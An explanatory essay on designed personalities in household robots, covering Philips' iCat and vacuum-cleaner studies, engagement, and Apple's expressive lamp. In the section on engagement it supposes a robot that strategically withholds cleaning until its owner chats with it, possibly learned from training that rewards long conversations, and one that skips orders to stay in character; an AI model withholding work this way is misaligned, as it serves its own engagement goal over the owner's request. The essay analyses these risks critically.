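# Household robots with designed personalities: user preferences, engagement and the risk of unreliable or withheld service

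## What it means for an appliance to have a personality

A household robot does a domestic job, such as vacuuming a floor, without a person steering it. Designers of these robots, and of more ordinary appliances that move or talk, often give them a personality by adjusting how they move, sound, light up and speak, so that owners will find them calm, for instance, or cheerful. The designers often begin by asking prospective buyers what sort of personality they would like to live with. Robot vacuum cleaners are the most familiar of these products. Others include talking toys, companion robots and newer robots in which a language model, software trained on text to generate replies, chooses what the machine does next.

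Owners buy a household robot to do a job, and its personality can help with that job or get in the way. Telling which is happening requires a few distinctions that people tend to blur in everyday talk about robots.

### Why people see character in a machine that moves

People readily attribute motives to moving objects. In 1944 the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel found that viewers described even simple moving shapes in social and emotional terms. *Perception of Affect Elicited by Robot Motion* (Saerbeck and Bartneck, 2010) cites later work by Tremoulet and Feldman in which a change of speed and a change of direction were enough to make an object seem alive. A robot vacuum cleaner makes both changes as it cleans.

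It is less clear why people do this. One explanation is that being able to tell whether a mountain lion was hunting or just wandering about helped our ancestors survive. Another is that when an object turns for no obvious reason, people use social reasoning to infer a hidden one, such as a need or a mood. The second explanation suits the robot vacuum cleaner especially well, because people watching it can't see what makes it turn (a bump sensor, a stored map, or a rule for picking a new direction). Julie Carpenter, who researches how people interact with new technology, told the broadcaster TRT World that when something moves around a room with apparent purpose, "we associate that with something having an inner awareness or goals". People do this even when they know that the robot has very little autonomy.

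Anthropomorphism is the attribution of human qualities to something that is not human. Machine personality is one form of it, consisting of the stable human-like traits that people attribute to a machine because of how it behaves. In *Robot Vacuum Cleaner Personality and Behavior*, Hendriks, Meerbeek and colleagues (2010) set out to design a vacuum cleaner with the character its users wanted. They similarly define personality as the use of human characteristics to describe the machine. They also list words that earlier researchers heard people use about the Roomba, iRobot's disc-shaped vacuum cleaner, which some owners name. These include stubborn, silly, crazy, intelligent and dumb. iRobot presumably did not set out to make the Roomba stubborn, but the word fairly describes how it looks when its sensor and turning rule lead it to hit the same chair leg four times.

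An appliance's designed personality is not evidence that the machine feels anything. Sherry Turkle, a professor at MIT, told TRT World, "The performance of empathy is not empathy." She worries that scripted reactions make a machine seem more aware than it is. Even someone who disagrees with Turkle about what machines might one day feel has no reason to treat a vacuum cleaner's sigh as a sign of feeling, because a designer added it for the listener's benefit.

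If personality is something people attribute to a robot, a designer can't simply install it. Christoforakos, Diefenbach and Ullrich point out in *Designing Robots with Personality* that a designer may intend a robot to be supportive and service-minded, but users may find it ignorant and distant. Designers can only find out how users see the robot by asking them.

### The Big Five at home

Designers usually borrow terms from psychology to describe an appliance's personality. The Big Five, the standard model of human personality, has five dimensions that each run from low to high: neuroticism, extraversion, openness, agreeableness and conscientiousness.

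Neuroticism is proneness to worry and upset, and a vacuum cleaner that jerked back from every chair leg with a squeak would strike most people as high in it. A kitchen speaker that greets everyone who walks in seems extraverted, while one that talks only when spoken to seems introverted. Openness covers curiosity and a taste for novelty, so an oven that keeps proposing unfamiliar recipes would seem open. A robot carrying laundry that stops in the hallway to let someone pass looks agreeable. A robot mower that cuts every strip, in order, at the same hour each Tuesday looks conscientious.

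Four of the Big Five personality traits mostly affect a robot's manner, but conscientiousness also affects how it does its job. *Robot Character Generation and Adaptive Human-Robot Interaction with Personality Shaping* (2025) describes a robot whose character a language model creates from numerical Big Five values, from a written description or at random. A robot set to low conscientiousness might "forget tasks, or fail to follow through on routines", and so come across as carefree but less reliable. The same paper treats some randomness as a benefit, on the ground that unpredictable actions make a robot look as if it thinks for itself. Christoforakos and colleagues report a related idea, that people may accept a somewhat independent robot roommate more readily than a submissive one. That may be true of a roommate, but it is harder to see why people would want independence in an appliance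 such as a dishwasher.

Some researchers doubt that traits are the right tool at all. Dobrosovestnova, Reinboth and Weiss (2024), in *Towards an Integrative Framework for Robot Personality Research*, argue that the field's reliance on traits has narrowed the question to which stable traits a designer can build in and which humans will respond to them. They point to other parts of personality psychology, which study how people adapt and the stories they tell about themselves. Christoforakos and colleagues raise a more practical objection from their work with robot designers, which is that the right behaviour depends on who is in the room. A patient in rehabilitation might do well with a robot that is very present and keeps suggesting exercises, while the patient's nurse might need something neutral. They therefore recommend designing a role, such as coach or friend, before a character. Both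 objections count against using the Big Five as a recipe for building robots, but it still works well enough as a list of words for what people think they see.

### One trip to the charger

Hendriks and colleagues broke expression down into properties a designer can adjust: the space, timing and force of motion, the loudness, pitch and timbre of sound, and the timing of light. Recharging, one of the situations they filmed, is a good example because the robot simply has to reach its dock when its battery is low. Here are three invented ways it could make the trip.

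| | Calm | Anxious | Sulky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Steady, slowing gently near the dock | Sudden bursts and stops | A late start, then a crawl |
| Path | One smooth curve | Sharp turns, many small corrections | A wide detour around the people in the room |
| Sound | A low, even hum | Quick, high beeps | A falling note, then silence |
| Light | A slow, regular pulse | Fast, irregular flashing | Goes dark before the robot arrives |

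In all three cases the battery ends up full.

Saerbeck and Bartneck tested how far people see moods like these in a robot's motion. They showed 18 adults a Roomba driving a loop through a room and the iCat, a cat-shaped research robot about 40 centimetres tall, turning its head to look at two objects. Each robot performed its task in nine ways, combining three levels of acceleration with three levels of curvature (how tightly it turned), and participants rated the emotion they saw after each one. Acceleration predicted how aroused, or worked up, the robot seemed. Whether the feeling seemed pleasant or unpleasant was harder to predict and depended at least partly on the combination of acceleration and curvature. The type of robot made no difference, even though one had a face and the other was a disc. This evidence supports the anxious column better than the sulky one, since jerky driving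 reliably conveys agitation and a bad mood is harder to convey.

A later experiment, described in Oregon State University's *Robot vacuum cleaner conveys Seven Dwarf personalities by movement alone* (2020), came closer to moods. Heather Knight's laboratory programmed a Neato vacuum cleaner to move like Happy, Sleepy or Grumpy. Happy approached people smoothly at moderate speed. Sleepy also approached them, but with delays and gentler acceleration, while Grumpy avoided them and drove erratically. Participants who did not know which character they were watching rated Grumpy the least polite and least friendly, and Happy the friendliest and smartest. The headline slightly overstates the result, because participants rated only politeness, friendliness and intelligence, and even the most polite robots scored only just above neutral.

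People can also mistake a mechanical fault for a mood when they interpret a robot's movement. For example, a worn wheel can make a robot lurch and correct itself, and its owner may think it is nervous.

### What expression is good for, and who benefits

Functional behaviour is what a machine does to complete its task. Expressive behaviour is movement, sound, light or speech that conveys an attitude, intention or feeling beyond what the task needs. If a robot plays a falling note as it returns to its charger, reaching the dock is functional and the note is expressive. A rough test is to remove the behaviour and see whether the machine can still complete its task, which in this case is charging its battery.

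Functional and expressive movement overlap in practice. Functional movement makes an impression whether or not anyone planned it, and Saerbeck and Bartneck warn that a robot tuned purely for speed and cleaning can look aggressive or nervous. Expressive movement can also have practical drawbacks, since a detour meant to look sulky uses up battery.

The best argument for making a robot expressive is that expression shows people what it will do next. People who share a corridor with a robot want to know where it is heading, the question in the title of a paper on robots in workplaces, *But where are you going*. TRT World reports that the design agency NewDealDesign gave a delivery robot lights that indicate which way it is about to turn. Posture can also signal what a robot intends. For handing over an object, *Designing Dynamic Robot Characters to Improve Robot-Human Communications* (2023)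 recommends an unmistakable carrying pose, with the object held close, followed by a movement towards the person's torso to signal the offer. The paper also describes a slight "breathing" motion that shows people a motionless robot is waiting rather than switched off.

Hendriks and colleagues extend this argument from single signals to whole personalities. If a robot behaves consistently, they argue, its owner forms a picture of it and can predict how it will respond. This is plausible, but they did not test it, and they left whether people understand and trust such a robot to later research.

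Personality may also help a company sell robots and make owners more attached to them. IEEE Spectrum's *How to Give Robot Vacuums a Personality* compares the Roomba, whose route looked haphazard, with Neato's XV-11, which drove in straight lines. The magazine observed that the Neato seemed smarter to people whether or not it cleaned better, and that this affected which one they bought. On attachment, Jonathan Gratch, who studies virtual human interactions at the University of Southern California, told TRT World that once people feel something has emotion, it "merits protection from harm". A robot apparently doesn't need to look human for people to bond with it. *Customizing Robot Personality* (2026) found that letting people adjust a robot's personality improved their rapport with it, and that robots without a human shape accounted for most of the gain. An owner who feels protective towards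 a vacuum cleaner might also put up with more of its faults and use it for longer, which a company would welcome, but this is a guess.

Christoforakos and colleagues note that because a home device is present at intimate moments, some people might prefer one with fewer social cues to protect their privacy.

Douglas Adams's comic novel *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy* (1979) is an early example of personality as a selling point for machines. One character reads in a spaceship's brochure that its robots and computers come with "Genuine People Personalities". The doors have "a cheerful and sunny disposition", according to a passage quoted in *Chapter 11* of the LitCharts study guide. Marvin, the ship's depressed robot, finds all of this ghastly and complains bitterly about having to fetch two hitchhikers. He does fetch them after some persuading, so even in the joke a bad-tempered robot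 can still do its job.

### Engagement, and four ways to leave a floor dirty

Engagement, the industry's term for repeat use, is how often, how long or how intensely a person interacts with a machine. Researchers tend to use the word as praise. For example, *Exploring Robot Personality Traits and Their Influence on User Affect and Experience* (2025), on robots for mental well-being, presents its results as a step towards "more engaging and supportive social robots". Praising engagement makes some sense for a robot whose purpose is conversation, but very little for a vacuum cleaner, which can do its job perfectly with almost no engagement by cleaning the whole house while everybody is at work.

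A product is engagement-driven when its makers have designed or trained it to increase engagement, whether or not that serves the user. Makers can also discourage heavy use. RoboKind, whose robot Milo helps teach social behaviour to autistic children, told TRT World that it recommends only three to five half-hour sessions a week, partly so that the children use the skills in real life.

Engagement matters for chores because it gives a robot's makers a goal other than cleaning the floor. Suppose an owner tells the robot to vacuum up rice spilled all over the kitchen, goes out, and comes back an hour later to find the rice still there. At least four things could explain this.

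The robot may have refused, meaning that it understood the order but decided not to carry it out. For example, its camera may have detected a puddle among the rice, and its software may prohibit vacuuming water.

A robot fails when it tries to do a task but does not complete it, for example because a phone cable winds around its brush. A robot that cleans the hallway because it misheard "kitchen" has also failed, not refused.

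Strategic withholding means that a robot holds back work it could do in order to obtain something, such as attention. For example, a robot might stay on its dock until its owner sits down and chats with it, even though the floor is dry, the battery is full and the way is clear. The robot does not need to feel lonely to behave this way. A designer could program the rule explicitly, or a training process that rewards long conversations could produce the same behaviour without anyone intending it.

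The last possibility is withdrawal of service, in which a product loses functions because its maker or operator stops, restricts or loses the supporting service. For example, a robot's motor and brush may still work, but the company has switched off the server that passes on the owner's commands.

A refusal, a failure, withholding and a withdrawal of service can all look the same from the kitchen door, with rice on the floor and a robot that isn't moving. They differ in what would get the floor clean. Wiping up the puddle ends a refusal caused by a puddle, and cutting the cable loose ends a failure caused by a tangled cable. If the robot is withholding cleaning to get a chat, chatting with it ends the withholding. But if it learns from its owner's responses, the chat also makes it more likely to withhold cleaning again. No one in the kitchen can reverse a withdrawal of service.

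A designed personality makes it harder to tell whether a robot has failed or refused. A robot that habitually acts sulky will look as if it is refusing to work when its brush has jammed, and a company whose server is broken could have its robot say it feels tired. A robot with low conscientiousness is even harder to classify, because nothing in it has broken and it isn't skipping work to get something. If its software registered the order and skipped it to stay in character, that counts as a refusal, although an owner who hears "oh, I forgot" will reasonably take it for a failure.

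## A television guide and a vacuum cleaner: two Philips studies of preferred personality

Between about 2005 and 2010, researchers at Philips, the Dutch electronics company, asked people what personality they wanted in two household robots: a vacuum cleaner and a robotic cat that suggested television programmes. People wanted the cat to be outgoing and friendly, and the vacuum cleaner to be calm, methodical and out of the way. Bernt Meerbeek of Philips Research worked on both projects. The vacuum cleaner project also produced a step-by-step account of how designers turn such wishes into movement, sound and light.

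### A robotic cat that suggested television programmes

The cat was iCat, the research robot that Saerbeck and Bartneck later used in their experiment on motion and emotion. Meerbeek, Hoonhout and colleagues describe it in the magazine *ERCIM News*. Thirteen small motors move its head, eyebrows, eyes, eyelids and mouth to make facial expressions. It has a camera in its nose, a microphone in each foot, and coloured lights in its ears that can show whether it is asleep, awake, busy or listening.

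The iCat television assistant talked with people to find a programme that suited their interests. *The influence of robot personality on perceived and preferred level of user control* (Meerbeek, Hoonhout and colleagues, 2008) reports two experiments with it. One showed that varying the assistant's social cues could give it a convincing personality. In the other, people preferred an extraverted and agreeable assistant to a more introverted and formal one.

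The team also studied how much control people wanted over the conversation. Its earlier paper, *Investigating the relationship between the personality of a robotic TV assistant* (2006), describes four prototypes that combined two personalities with two levels of user control. In the high-control versions, the person gave spoken commands and might say "find a film for nine o'clock", while in the low-control versions iCat led a conversation in ordinary language and might begin by asking what the person felt like watching. The young and middle-aged adults who took part liked the extraverted, friendly iCat with low control best.

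Personality and control also interacted, meaning that how much people liked an outgoing assistant depended partly on who was leading the conversation. A designer who gives the winning prototype's outgoing manner to a machine that waits for commands therefore can't expect people to like it just as much.

Another result that especially interested the researchers was that the robot's personality changed how much control people felt they had. They suggested that designers could use personality to make users feel more in control, and thought this would matter for machines that take over tedious jobs by themselves. It could well help, since people may stop using a machine that seems to boss them about. But personality could also make owners feel in control when they aren't, as when a vacuum cleaner politely asks "Shall I start?" and then starts whatever they reply. A stop button would give them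 more actual control.

The team also tried iCat as a games partner for children, who preferred playing with it to playing the same games on a computer. The children also liked a more extraverted, sociable version better than a neutral one. The *ERCIM News* article gives the winner of each comparison but not the margin, so it's hard to tell how strong these preferences were. In the comparison of television assistants, the extraverted assistant was also friendly and the introverted one was formal, so it's unclear whether people wanted a talkative guide or just a friendly one.

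### Six interviews about a vacuum cleaner

Bram Hendriks, a design student at Delft University of Technology, studied robot vacuum cleaners at Philips for his graduation project. He and his colleagues knew about the iCat result and a similar finding for computers, but pointed out that those machines had a social function, whereas a vacuum cleaner mainly provides a service. They therefore asked people what they wanted from a vacuum cleaner.

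The researchers interviewed six Dutch people, two women and four men, who had busy schedules and either worked with technology or liked it. They chose people who would probably be among the first to buy a robot vacuum cleaner. After showing the interviewees pictures of various models, the researchers presented thirty cards in random order, each naming one personality characteristic. The characteristics came from standard Big Five questionnaires, six for each dimension, with three that fitted a high score and three that fitted a low one. The interviewees judged how desirable each characteristic would be in a vacuum cleaner.

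All six wanted the robot to be calm, efficient and systematic. Five of the six wanted it to be cooperative and polite and to like routines.

The cards also prompted people to explain what they meant by words such as "calm", which was at least as useful to the designers as the scores. The interviewees said a calm vacuum cleaner would not make a lot of noise or disturb them unnecessarily, and should show that it was in control of the situation. A designer can act on that, for instance by making the robot quieter or having it wait until a phone call is over.

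The six favourite traits cover four of the Big Five dimensions. Calm is the low end of neuroticism, and liking routines is the low end of openness. Polite and cooperative belong to agreeableness, and efficient and systematic to conscientiousness. Extraversion, which had helped iCat win, is missing. The interviewees seem to have wanted less of it, because the characteristics they added themselves included "not cuddlesome" and "not too present". They also added "not sneaky" and "not depressed".

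### From the word "systematic" to a movement

An earlier Philips project on a household robot had produced a method for turning a list of personality traits into robot behaviour, which Meerbeek, Saerbeck and Bartneck (2009) set out in *Towards a Design Method for Expressive Robots*. They began with trait cards too, and used people's answers to write a 300 to 400 word description of the robot's character. Four actors from an improvisational theatre group studied the description and then played the robot in a furnished living room, using movement and sounds but no words. The designers adapted the actors' behaviour to what a robot could do, made 3D animations of the results, and asked 12 people to say what they thought was happening as they watched. The designers planned to use the answers in another round of design.

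The translation is necessary because most household robots have no arms or face. In the 2009 project, one actor looked around and pretended to take photographs to show that the robot was exploring. The designers converted this into repeated turns to the left and right, flashing white lights and a clicking sound. The flash and click are purely expressive, since a robot can explore a room without them. They could also mislead people, who may reasonably think that the robot has photographed them.

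Hendriks and colleagues used a similar method. Focus groups of possible users discussed what a vacuum cleaner might encounter at home, and the researchers chose ten situations, including recharging and cleaning a dirty spot. Actors then played a vacuum cleaner with the desired personality in these situations. Most crawled or walked slowly around the room, often making vacuuming noises, and the researchers gave them props such as macaroni to clean up.

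The trait "systematic" shows how the whole process worked. It began as a word on a card, and all six interviewees wanted it. The researchers included it in the personality they gave the actors. One actor, playing a robot at a dirty spot, cleaned the spot slowly with firm, repeated back-and-forth movements. The researchers used the film to describe the movement in terms that would also fit a machine, as slow, regular, tense and confined to a small area. A robot can reproduce this by passing over the same patch several times at a steady, low speed.

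The slow, regular strokes presumably make this movement look systematic. They are also a sensible way to pick up dirt, so here the same behaviour is both functional and expressive. But the actor was playing the whole personality at once, so no one can be sure which trait produced which part of the movement. For example, some people might see the tension in the strokes as determined, and others as the opposite of calm.

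As well as working with the actors, the team filmed several versions of the robot's behaviour and showed them to six possible users. The users said which versions they preferred with the desired personality in mind, and why. The researchers then improved the preferred versions and combined them in a final film.

Designers have less freedom with a vacuum cleaner than with a talking cat, because many of the features they can adjust also affect the cleaning. *Evaluation of Laban Effort Features based on the Social Attributes and Personality*, a University of Waterloo thesis, adapts Laban Effort, a system from dance for describing the quality of a movement, to the Create 2, a research robot from iRobot. Its experiment varied the robot's path, how tightly it turned, its speed and its vacuum power to test how each affected people's impressions. Reducing the vacuum power might make a robot seem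 gentler, but it would probably leave more dirt on the floor.

### Fifteen people watch a cardboard box

The final film was a five-minute video prototype, which designers use to show people a simulated product before building the real one. The team shot it in a Philips laboratory that looks like a living room. The vacuum cleaner was a cardboard box with a few details such as an on-off button. The researchers worked out its movements by steering a Roomba with a joystick. They added six small lights and the recorded sound of an ordinary vacuum cleaner.

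Fifteen people from the same target group, eight women and seven men, each thought aloud while watching the film. They then rated how well each of the thirty characteristics described the robot, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The table compares what the six interviewees had wanted with what the fifteen viewers saw.

| Trait | Interviewees who wanted it (of 6) | Viewers who agreed the robot had it (of 15) |
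|---|---|---|
| Calm | 6 | 12 |
| Systematic | 6 | 12 |
| Efficient | 6 | Less clear |
| Cooperative | 5 | 12 |
| Likes routines | 5 | 12 |
| Polite | 5 | 9 |

Viewers were surest about the two traits most closely related to how the robot worked. Eight strongly agreed that it was systematic and eight that it liked routines, while only two strongly agreed that it was calm. Efficiency was harder to judge, perhaps because the film compressed a whole cleaning session into five minutes and viewers couldn't inspect the floor. Some viewers commented on the robot's "amazing" ability to recharge, but that impression came from the editing.

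Fourteen of the fifteen participants gave the cardboard box a gender, usually by calling it "he". Three said it felt as if the robot was alive, three compared it to a dog or another domestic animal, and one compared it to an infant.

Hendriks and colleagues concluded that people recognised the intended personality. The ratings support this, but the viewers' own descriptions support it less well. When describing their overall impression of the robot, only three of the fifteen viewers called it calm and only two called it systematic. Agreeing with a word on a questionnaire is easier than thinking of it, so the ratings probably make the personality seem more obvious than it was. Two viewers called the robot boring, which the researchers attributed to it simply vacuuming the room systematically, roughly as the interviewees had asked.

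A film can be a reasonable substitute for a robot in this kind of test. *Evaluating extrovert and introvert behaviour of a domestic robot*, another video study, notes that film lets researchers reach more people, show everyone the same robot and change a scene without rebuilding anything. Hendriks and colleagues also cite an experiment in which people who watched someone else interact with a robot gave statistically comparable answers to people who interacted with it themselves. But a five-minute film can only capture a first impression. Hendriks and colleagues acknowledge that watching the film is not the same as living with the robot, and they recommend a long-term study in real homes.

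### How much six and fifteen people can show

All six interviewees wanted a calm vacuum cleaner, but six people are too few to estimate precisely how many buyers agree. Even if the six were a random sample of likely buyers, their answers would fit any true share from about 54% to 100%, which is the 95% confidence interval. If only 54% of buyers wanted a calm vacuum cleaner, the chance that six picked at random would all want one is 0.54 to the power of six, or about 2.5%, which is the conventional cutoff for the lower end of the interval.

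Five out of six is much weaker evidence. It is consistent with anything from about 36% to almost 100%, so we can't conclude from the interviews that even half of likely buyers want a polite vacuum cleaner. The viewers' ratings are similarly imprecise. The result for calm, systematic, cooperative and liking routines was twelve out of fifteen, which gives a range of about 52% to 96%. The result for polite was nine out of fifteen, or about 32% to 84%.

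The interviewees' answers weren't simply random, though. If all six people had tossed a coin for each of the thirty cards, the chance of three or more cards getting a unanimous yes would be only about 1%. The true chance is a little higher, because some cards are similar in meaning, and someone who wants "efficient" will probably also want "systematic".

The researchers also chose likely early buyers rather than a random sample. That makes sense for a company planning a product, but even a larger sample of busy Dutch people who like technology would not show what other people want, such as older people who live alone. Gallego Pérez, op den Akker and Evers (2012), in *Robot roles, personality and interaction behaviours*, interviewed elderly people about their daily lives for a European project on care robots. They found that loneliness and low mood were as much of a problem as practical tasks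 such as cleaning. Someone who is alone all day may be glad of a vacuum cleaner with a bit more presence than the "not too present" one that might suit someone who is out all day.

Small results can also seem bigger when other researchers repeat them. *Toward a Universal Concept of Artificial Personality* (2025), a paper about giving a robot arm a personality, summarises the interviews as showing that users "preferred a calm, polite, and cooperative vacuum cleaner". There were six users, of whom five wanted politeness and five wanted cooperation.

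Some of the words on the cards were also more informative than others. Everyone wanted an efficient vacuum cleaner, which isn't surprising, since hardly anyone wants an inefficient one. "Calm" is more useful to a designer, because a company might make a lively vacuum cleaner and some people might like it.

Hendriks and colleagues also tested only one personality, a problem that a bigger sample wouldn't have solved. Any vacuum cleaner that moves steadily across a room might seem systematic, whether or not a designer has thought about its character. According to IEEE Spectrum, people thought the Neato seemed smart because it drove in straight lines. To show that the design had an effect, the researchers would have needed a second film in which the same box did the same jobs in a different manner. They said they wanted to compare several personalities in later work.

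Heather Knight's laboratory at Oregon State University did make that kind of comparison by having one vacuum cleaner drive like Happy, Sleepy or Grumpy. Because the machine was the same each time, any difference in how friendly or polite people found it must have come from the way it drove. The experiment is therefore a better test than the Philips film of whether movement alone can change how people see a vacuum cleaner. But designers can't infer from a friendliness rating which of the three characters people would want at home. Someone who works in the living room might well prefer a robot that stays away to one that keeps coming over.

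People can also recognise a personality without benefiting from it. The fifteen viewers never had to predict what the robot would do next, fix it when it got stuck or decide whether to keep it after a month. One of them said it would be a great solution if people could trust it to clean well, a condition that has nothing to do with personality. Hendriks and colleagues also say that people expect a vacuum cleaner to leave a clean floor.

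### Why people wanted different things from the two robots

Hendriks and colleagues explained that a vacuum cleaner might need a different personality from iCat because iCat had a social job and a vacuum cleaner does not. This seems right. A television guide does its job by talking to people, so when an outgoing assistant asks someone what they enjoyed last week, the answer helps it choose a programme. The same question from a vacuum cleaner would interrupt its owner without helping it clean.

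People wanted iCat to be friendly and the vacuum cleaner to be polite and cooperative, so both groups wanted an agreeable robot. The two ideal personalities differ mainly in extraversion.

But the two studies used different methods as well as different robots. The iCat participants used a working prototype and compared the versions Philips had built, none of which Meerbeek and colleagues describe as calm or systematic. The participants who discussed the vacuum cleaner had only pictures and a set of cards. They never saw an extraverted vacuum cleaner in action, and perhaps some of them would have liked it.

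A better test would use the same questions for two different jobs. Gallego Pérez and colleagues did this in a pilot study of a cleaning robot and a robot museum guide. They found that people's attitudes to a robot's personality depended on its role, so they recommended testing robots in a variety of roles. The study was only a pilot, but it supports Hendriks and colleagues' explanation.

*From Fixed to Flexible* (2026), a more recent study of chatbots, found a similar pattern. In it, 60 people used a chatbot whose personality they could adjust during the conversation. They expected different personalities depending on whether the task involved information, emotional support or appraisal (helping people assess their own situation). The researchers concluded that people saw the chatbot in different social roles, such as a helper or a guide. Because the study used a chatbot, it can't settle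 what people want from a vacuum cleaner. But it suggests that asking people to choose one personality for a machine with several jobs may be a mistake, and the same might be true of a robot that both vacuums and chats.

A related question is whether all the robots in a household should have the same personality. *Towards Natural Language Environment* (2026) reports interviews with people about working with a group of robots through ordinary language. Nine participants thought that different personalities could help divide up the work or make the robots more enjoyable. Six preferred consistent personalities because they would make the robots easier to manage and keep the priority on getting tasks done. One of the nine added that a robot's personality should not interfere with its task. The six Dutch interviewees had said much the same about vacuum cleaners some 15 years earlier.

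The 2026 interviews also show why people might want more control over a household robot than they wanted over iCat. Many participants preferred to assign tasks themselves, which they thought was more efficient. They were happy for robots to do some jobs without constant supervision, but one participant worried that a robot with too much autonomy might move things that people were still using. A robot clearing away a half-finished jigsaw is more annoying than a television guide taking the lead and suggesting a dull programme, because the viewer can ask the guide for another.

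### Whether a robot should resemble its owner

Some people get on best with others who are like them, so a designer might consider matching a robot's personality to its owner's instead of to its job. Researchers at the University of Hertfordshire studied this in 2005. In a mock living room, 28 adults each met a robot that didn't look human and behaved in two styles. In its "socially ignorant" style, it treated the person as just another obstacle. In its "socially interactive" style, it took the person into account, for example by taking a less direct route across the room. The robot did some of this by itself, and the researchers controlled the rest remotely.

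Participants rated their own personality before the main sessions with the robot, and they also rated the robot's personality on the same list of traits. On the whole, they didn't see themselves as similar to the robot in either style, and they thought their own personalities were stronger. The answers varied with gender, age and experience of technology. Because most participants saw little resemblance in either style, the result doesn't show that people dislike robots that resemble them. It does suggest that matching a robot's personality to its owner's is difficult, since the owner may not see the resemblance the designer intended and may find the robot's personality weaker than their own.

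Brandon (2012), in *Effect personality matching on robot acceptance*, tested the idea more directly with 22 people aged 63 to 87, in the same Philips laboratory where the vacuum cleaner team had filmed. In the first of two experiments, Brandon compared robots about as extraverted as the participant with robots that were the opposite. Brandon expected people to be more comfortable with a similar robot, but they were slightly more anxious with it, a difference that was only marginally significant. In the second experiment, people tended to prefer a robot with a personality like their own.

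The two results conflict, and 22 people are too few to settle the matter. The participants' reasons are more helpful. They suggest that preferences depended on whether people thought of the robot as a companion or as a machine that provides a service, and on whether they liked it to express self-confidence. So the robot's job mattered even in a study designed to test similarity. When choosing a personality for a vacuum cleaner, it seems more sensible to start with its job than with its owner's personality.

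### What people ask for and what helps them

The Philips method assumes that people know what they want from a robot, or at least that giving them what they ask for is a good place to start. Some experiments give reason to doubt this.

In *Exploring Robot Personality Traits and Their Influence on User Affect and Experience*, 66 people did well-being exercises with a robot whose dialogue came from a language model. Each met one of three versions. The baseline had the personality users expected, while the other two were highly extraverted or highly neurotic. People rated the extraverted robot as the most enjoyable, which suggests that designers shouldn't simply build what people expect. Both the extraverted and the neurotic robot significantly improved people's emotional state, although few people would ask for a neurotic robot and all six of the Dutch interviewees had asked for a calm one.

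This doesn't mean that vacuum cleaners should be neurotic. A well-being robot is meant to affect how people feel, and someone doing the exercises may find it reassuring to talk to a robot that seems to worry too. A vacuum cleaner that voiced its worries would be tiresome. But the experiment does show that people's expectations are a poor guide to what they will enjoy, at least for a robot that talks.

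What people enjoy can also differ from what helps them do a job. *Toward a Universal Concept of Artificial Personality* describes an experiment in which people played a wire puzzle game alongside a mobile robot with a neutral, positive or negative personality, expressed through its voice, language and camera movements. People made fewer errors with the negative robot, though they probably would not have asked for it if designers had consulted them beforehand.

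In a preliminary study for *Robots with Attitudes* (2025), people read a conversation with either an agreeable or a non-agreeable chatbot meant to help with a shared task. They found the agreeable one more empathetic and intelligent, and said they would prefer it as a partner. But the non-agreeable chatbot was also uninterested in the task and less cooperative, so people may have been rejecting its poor help as much as its rudeness. The word "cooperative" on the vacuum cleaner cards is ambiguous in the same way. Someone who wants a cooperative vacuum cleaner may be thinking of its manner, or may just want it to clean the floor when asked.

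These results are hard to combine into general advice because the robots, tasks and measures are so different. Robert, Alahmad and colleagues (2020) reviewed 83 articles in *A Review of Personality in Human-Robot Interactions* and found the research fragmented, with no coherent framework. For the vacuum cleaner, one experiment is still missing. Researchers could give households the same robot with the same cleaning performance, but programme it to behave calmly in some homes, cheerfully in others and with no designed manner in the rest. After a few months, they could check how clean the floors were, how often people had needed to rescue the robot and whether they still used it.

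## A lamp, a refrigerator and a humanoid: when expression helps and when it gets in the way

Researchers at Apple have compared a robotic desk lamp with and without an expressive manner, though they used short videos instead of testing it in people's homes for months. Whether expression helps is also a question for two other recent designs: a talking head inside a refrigerator, built at Northeastern University, and Voxel, a small humanoid that the New York company Tuesday Labs plans to sell.

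### A lamp that looks before it moves

*ELEGNT* (Hu, Sivapurapu and colleagues, 2025) describes a lamp built from a six-jointed robot arm. Its head holds a light, a small projector and a camera, and the lamp can listen and speak. The researchers took the idea from *Luxo Jr.*, Pixar's short animated film about two desk lamps.

When someone opens a book and asks the lamp for light, it could take the shortest route to the book and switch on, or it could first glance at the book and tilt its head as if curious. Either way, it ends in the same position with the light on. Hu and colleagues therefore judge functional movement by whether the lamp reaches its goal, and expressive movement by what its path conveys. A path can convey an intention (where the lamp is about to go), attention (what it is looking at), an attitude such as hesitation, or an emotion.

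They combine the two in a formula. The lamp should choose the movements that make this total as large as possible:

F(τ) + γE(τ)

Here τ (tau) is the lamp's path, divided into small time steps. F, the functional score, is the number of steps the lamp spends in its goal position. E adds up how expressive each step is. The weight γ (gamma) sets how much expression counts, and when γ is zero, expression doesn't count at all. Hu and colleagues note that γ could vary with the task and the user.

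F gives the lamp one point for each step it spends at the goal. If a tilt of the head makes the lamp reach the book three steps later, F falls by three, so the tilt is worthwhile only if it adds more than three to γE.

Under this formula, expression could also displace the task. E counts every step too, so if γ is high enough, a step of dancing scores more than a step of lighting the book. The lamp then gets its highest total by dancing and never reaching the book. No one would set γ that high on purpose, but a company that kept raising it because customers enjoyed the dancing would be heading towards that level.

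Apple's lamp doesn't calculate this formula, which for now is a way of thinking about the trade-off. Researchers and animators designed the lamp's movements by hand and recorded them, and Hu and colleagues leave generating such movements automatically to later work.

### What 21 people thought of the lamp

Hu and colleagues filmed the lamp in six scenarios, each with a functional and an expressive version.

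| Scenario | Functional version | Expression added |
|---|---|---|
| Lighting a photograph | Moves where the person's hand directs it | Leans towards the object and looks back at the person |
| Projecting a how-to video | Moves into position and projects | Looks at what the person is doing |
| Failing to reach a spot | Tries, reaches its limit and reports the error aloud | Hesitates, stretches and shakes its head before speaking |
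| Reminding someone to drink water | Points at the cup, lights up and speaks | Pushes the cup towards the person and looks at them |
| Having a conversation | Speaks | Looks and points, dances when excited, hangs its head when sad |
| Playing music | Plays without moving | Dances in time |

The researchers recruited 30 people inside the company and kept the answers of 21, after dropping incomplete responses and any that took less than ten minutes. Participants watched videos of someone else using the lamp. For each video, they rated six things from 0 to 100, including how intelligent and engaging the lamp seemed and whether they would want to use it. The expressive lamp averaged about 56 and the functional one about 29.

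The difference is large and probably not due to chance. The exact significance levels are less reliable, because the researchers used a statistical test meant for two separate groups, although the same people rated both versions. Some participants may also have guessed which version their colleagues had worked harder on.

The expressive lamp did significantly better on all six ratings for music, conversation and the water reminder. For the photograph, the projection and the failed reach, the two versions did not differ significantly in how intelligent or engaging they seemed, or in whether people wanted to interact with them. With only 21 people, the study could have missed a small benefit, but the comments suggest that expression sometimes got in the way. One participant wanted the photography lamp to make only the movements the task required, and others found the expressive version less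 steady or less predictable.

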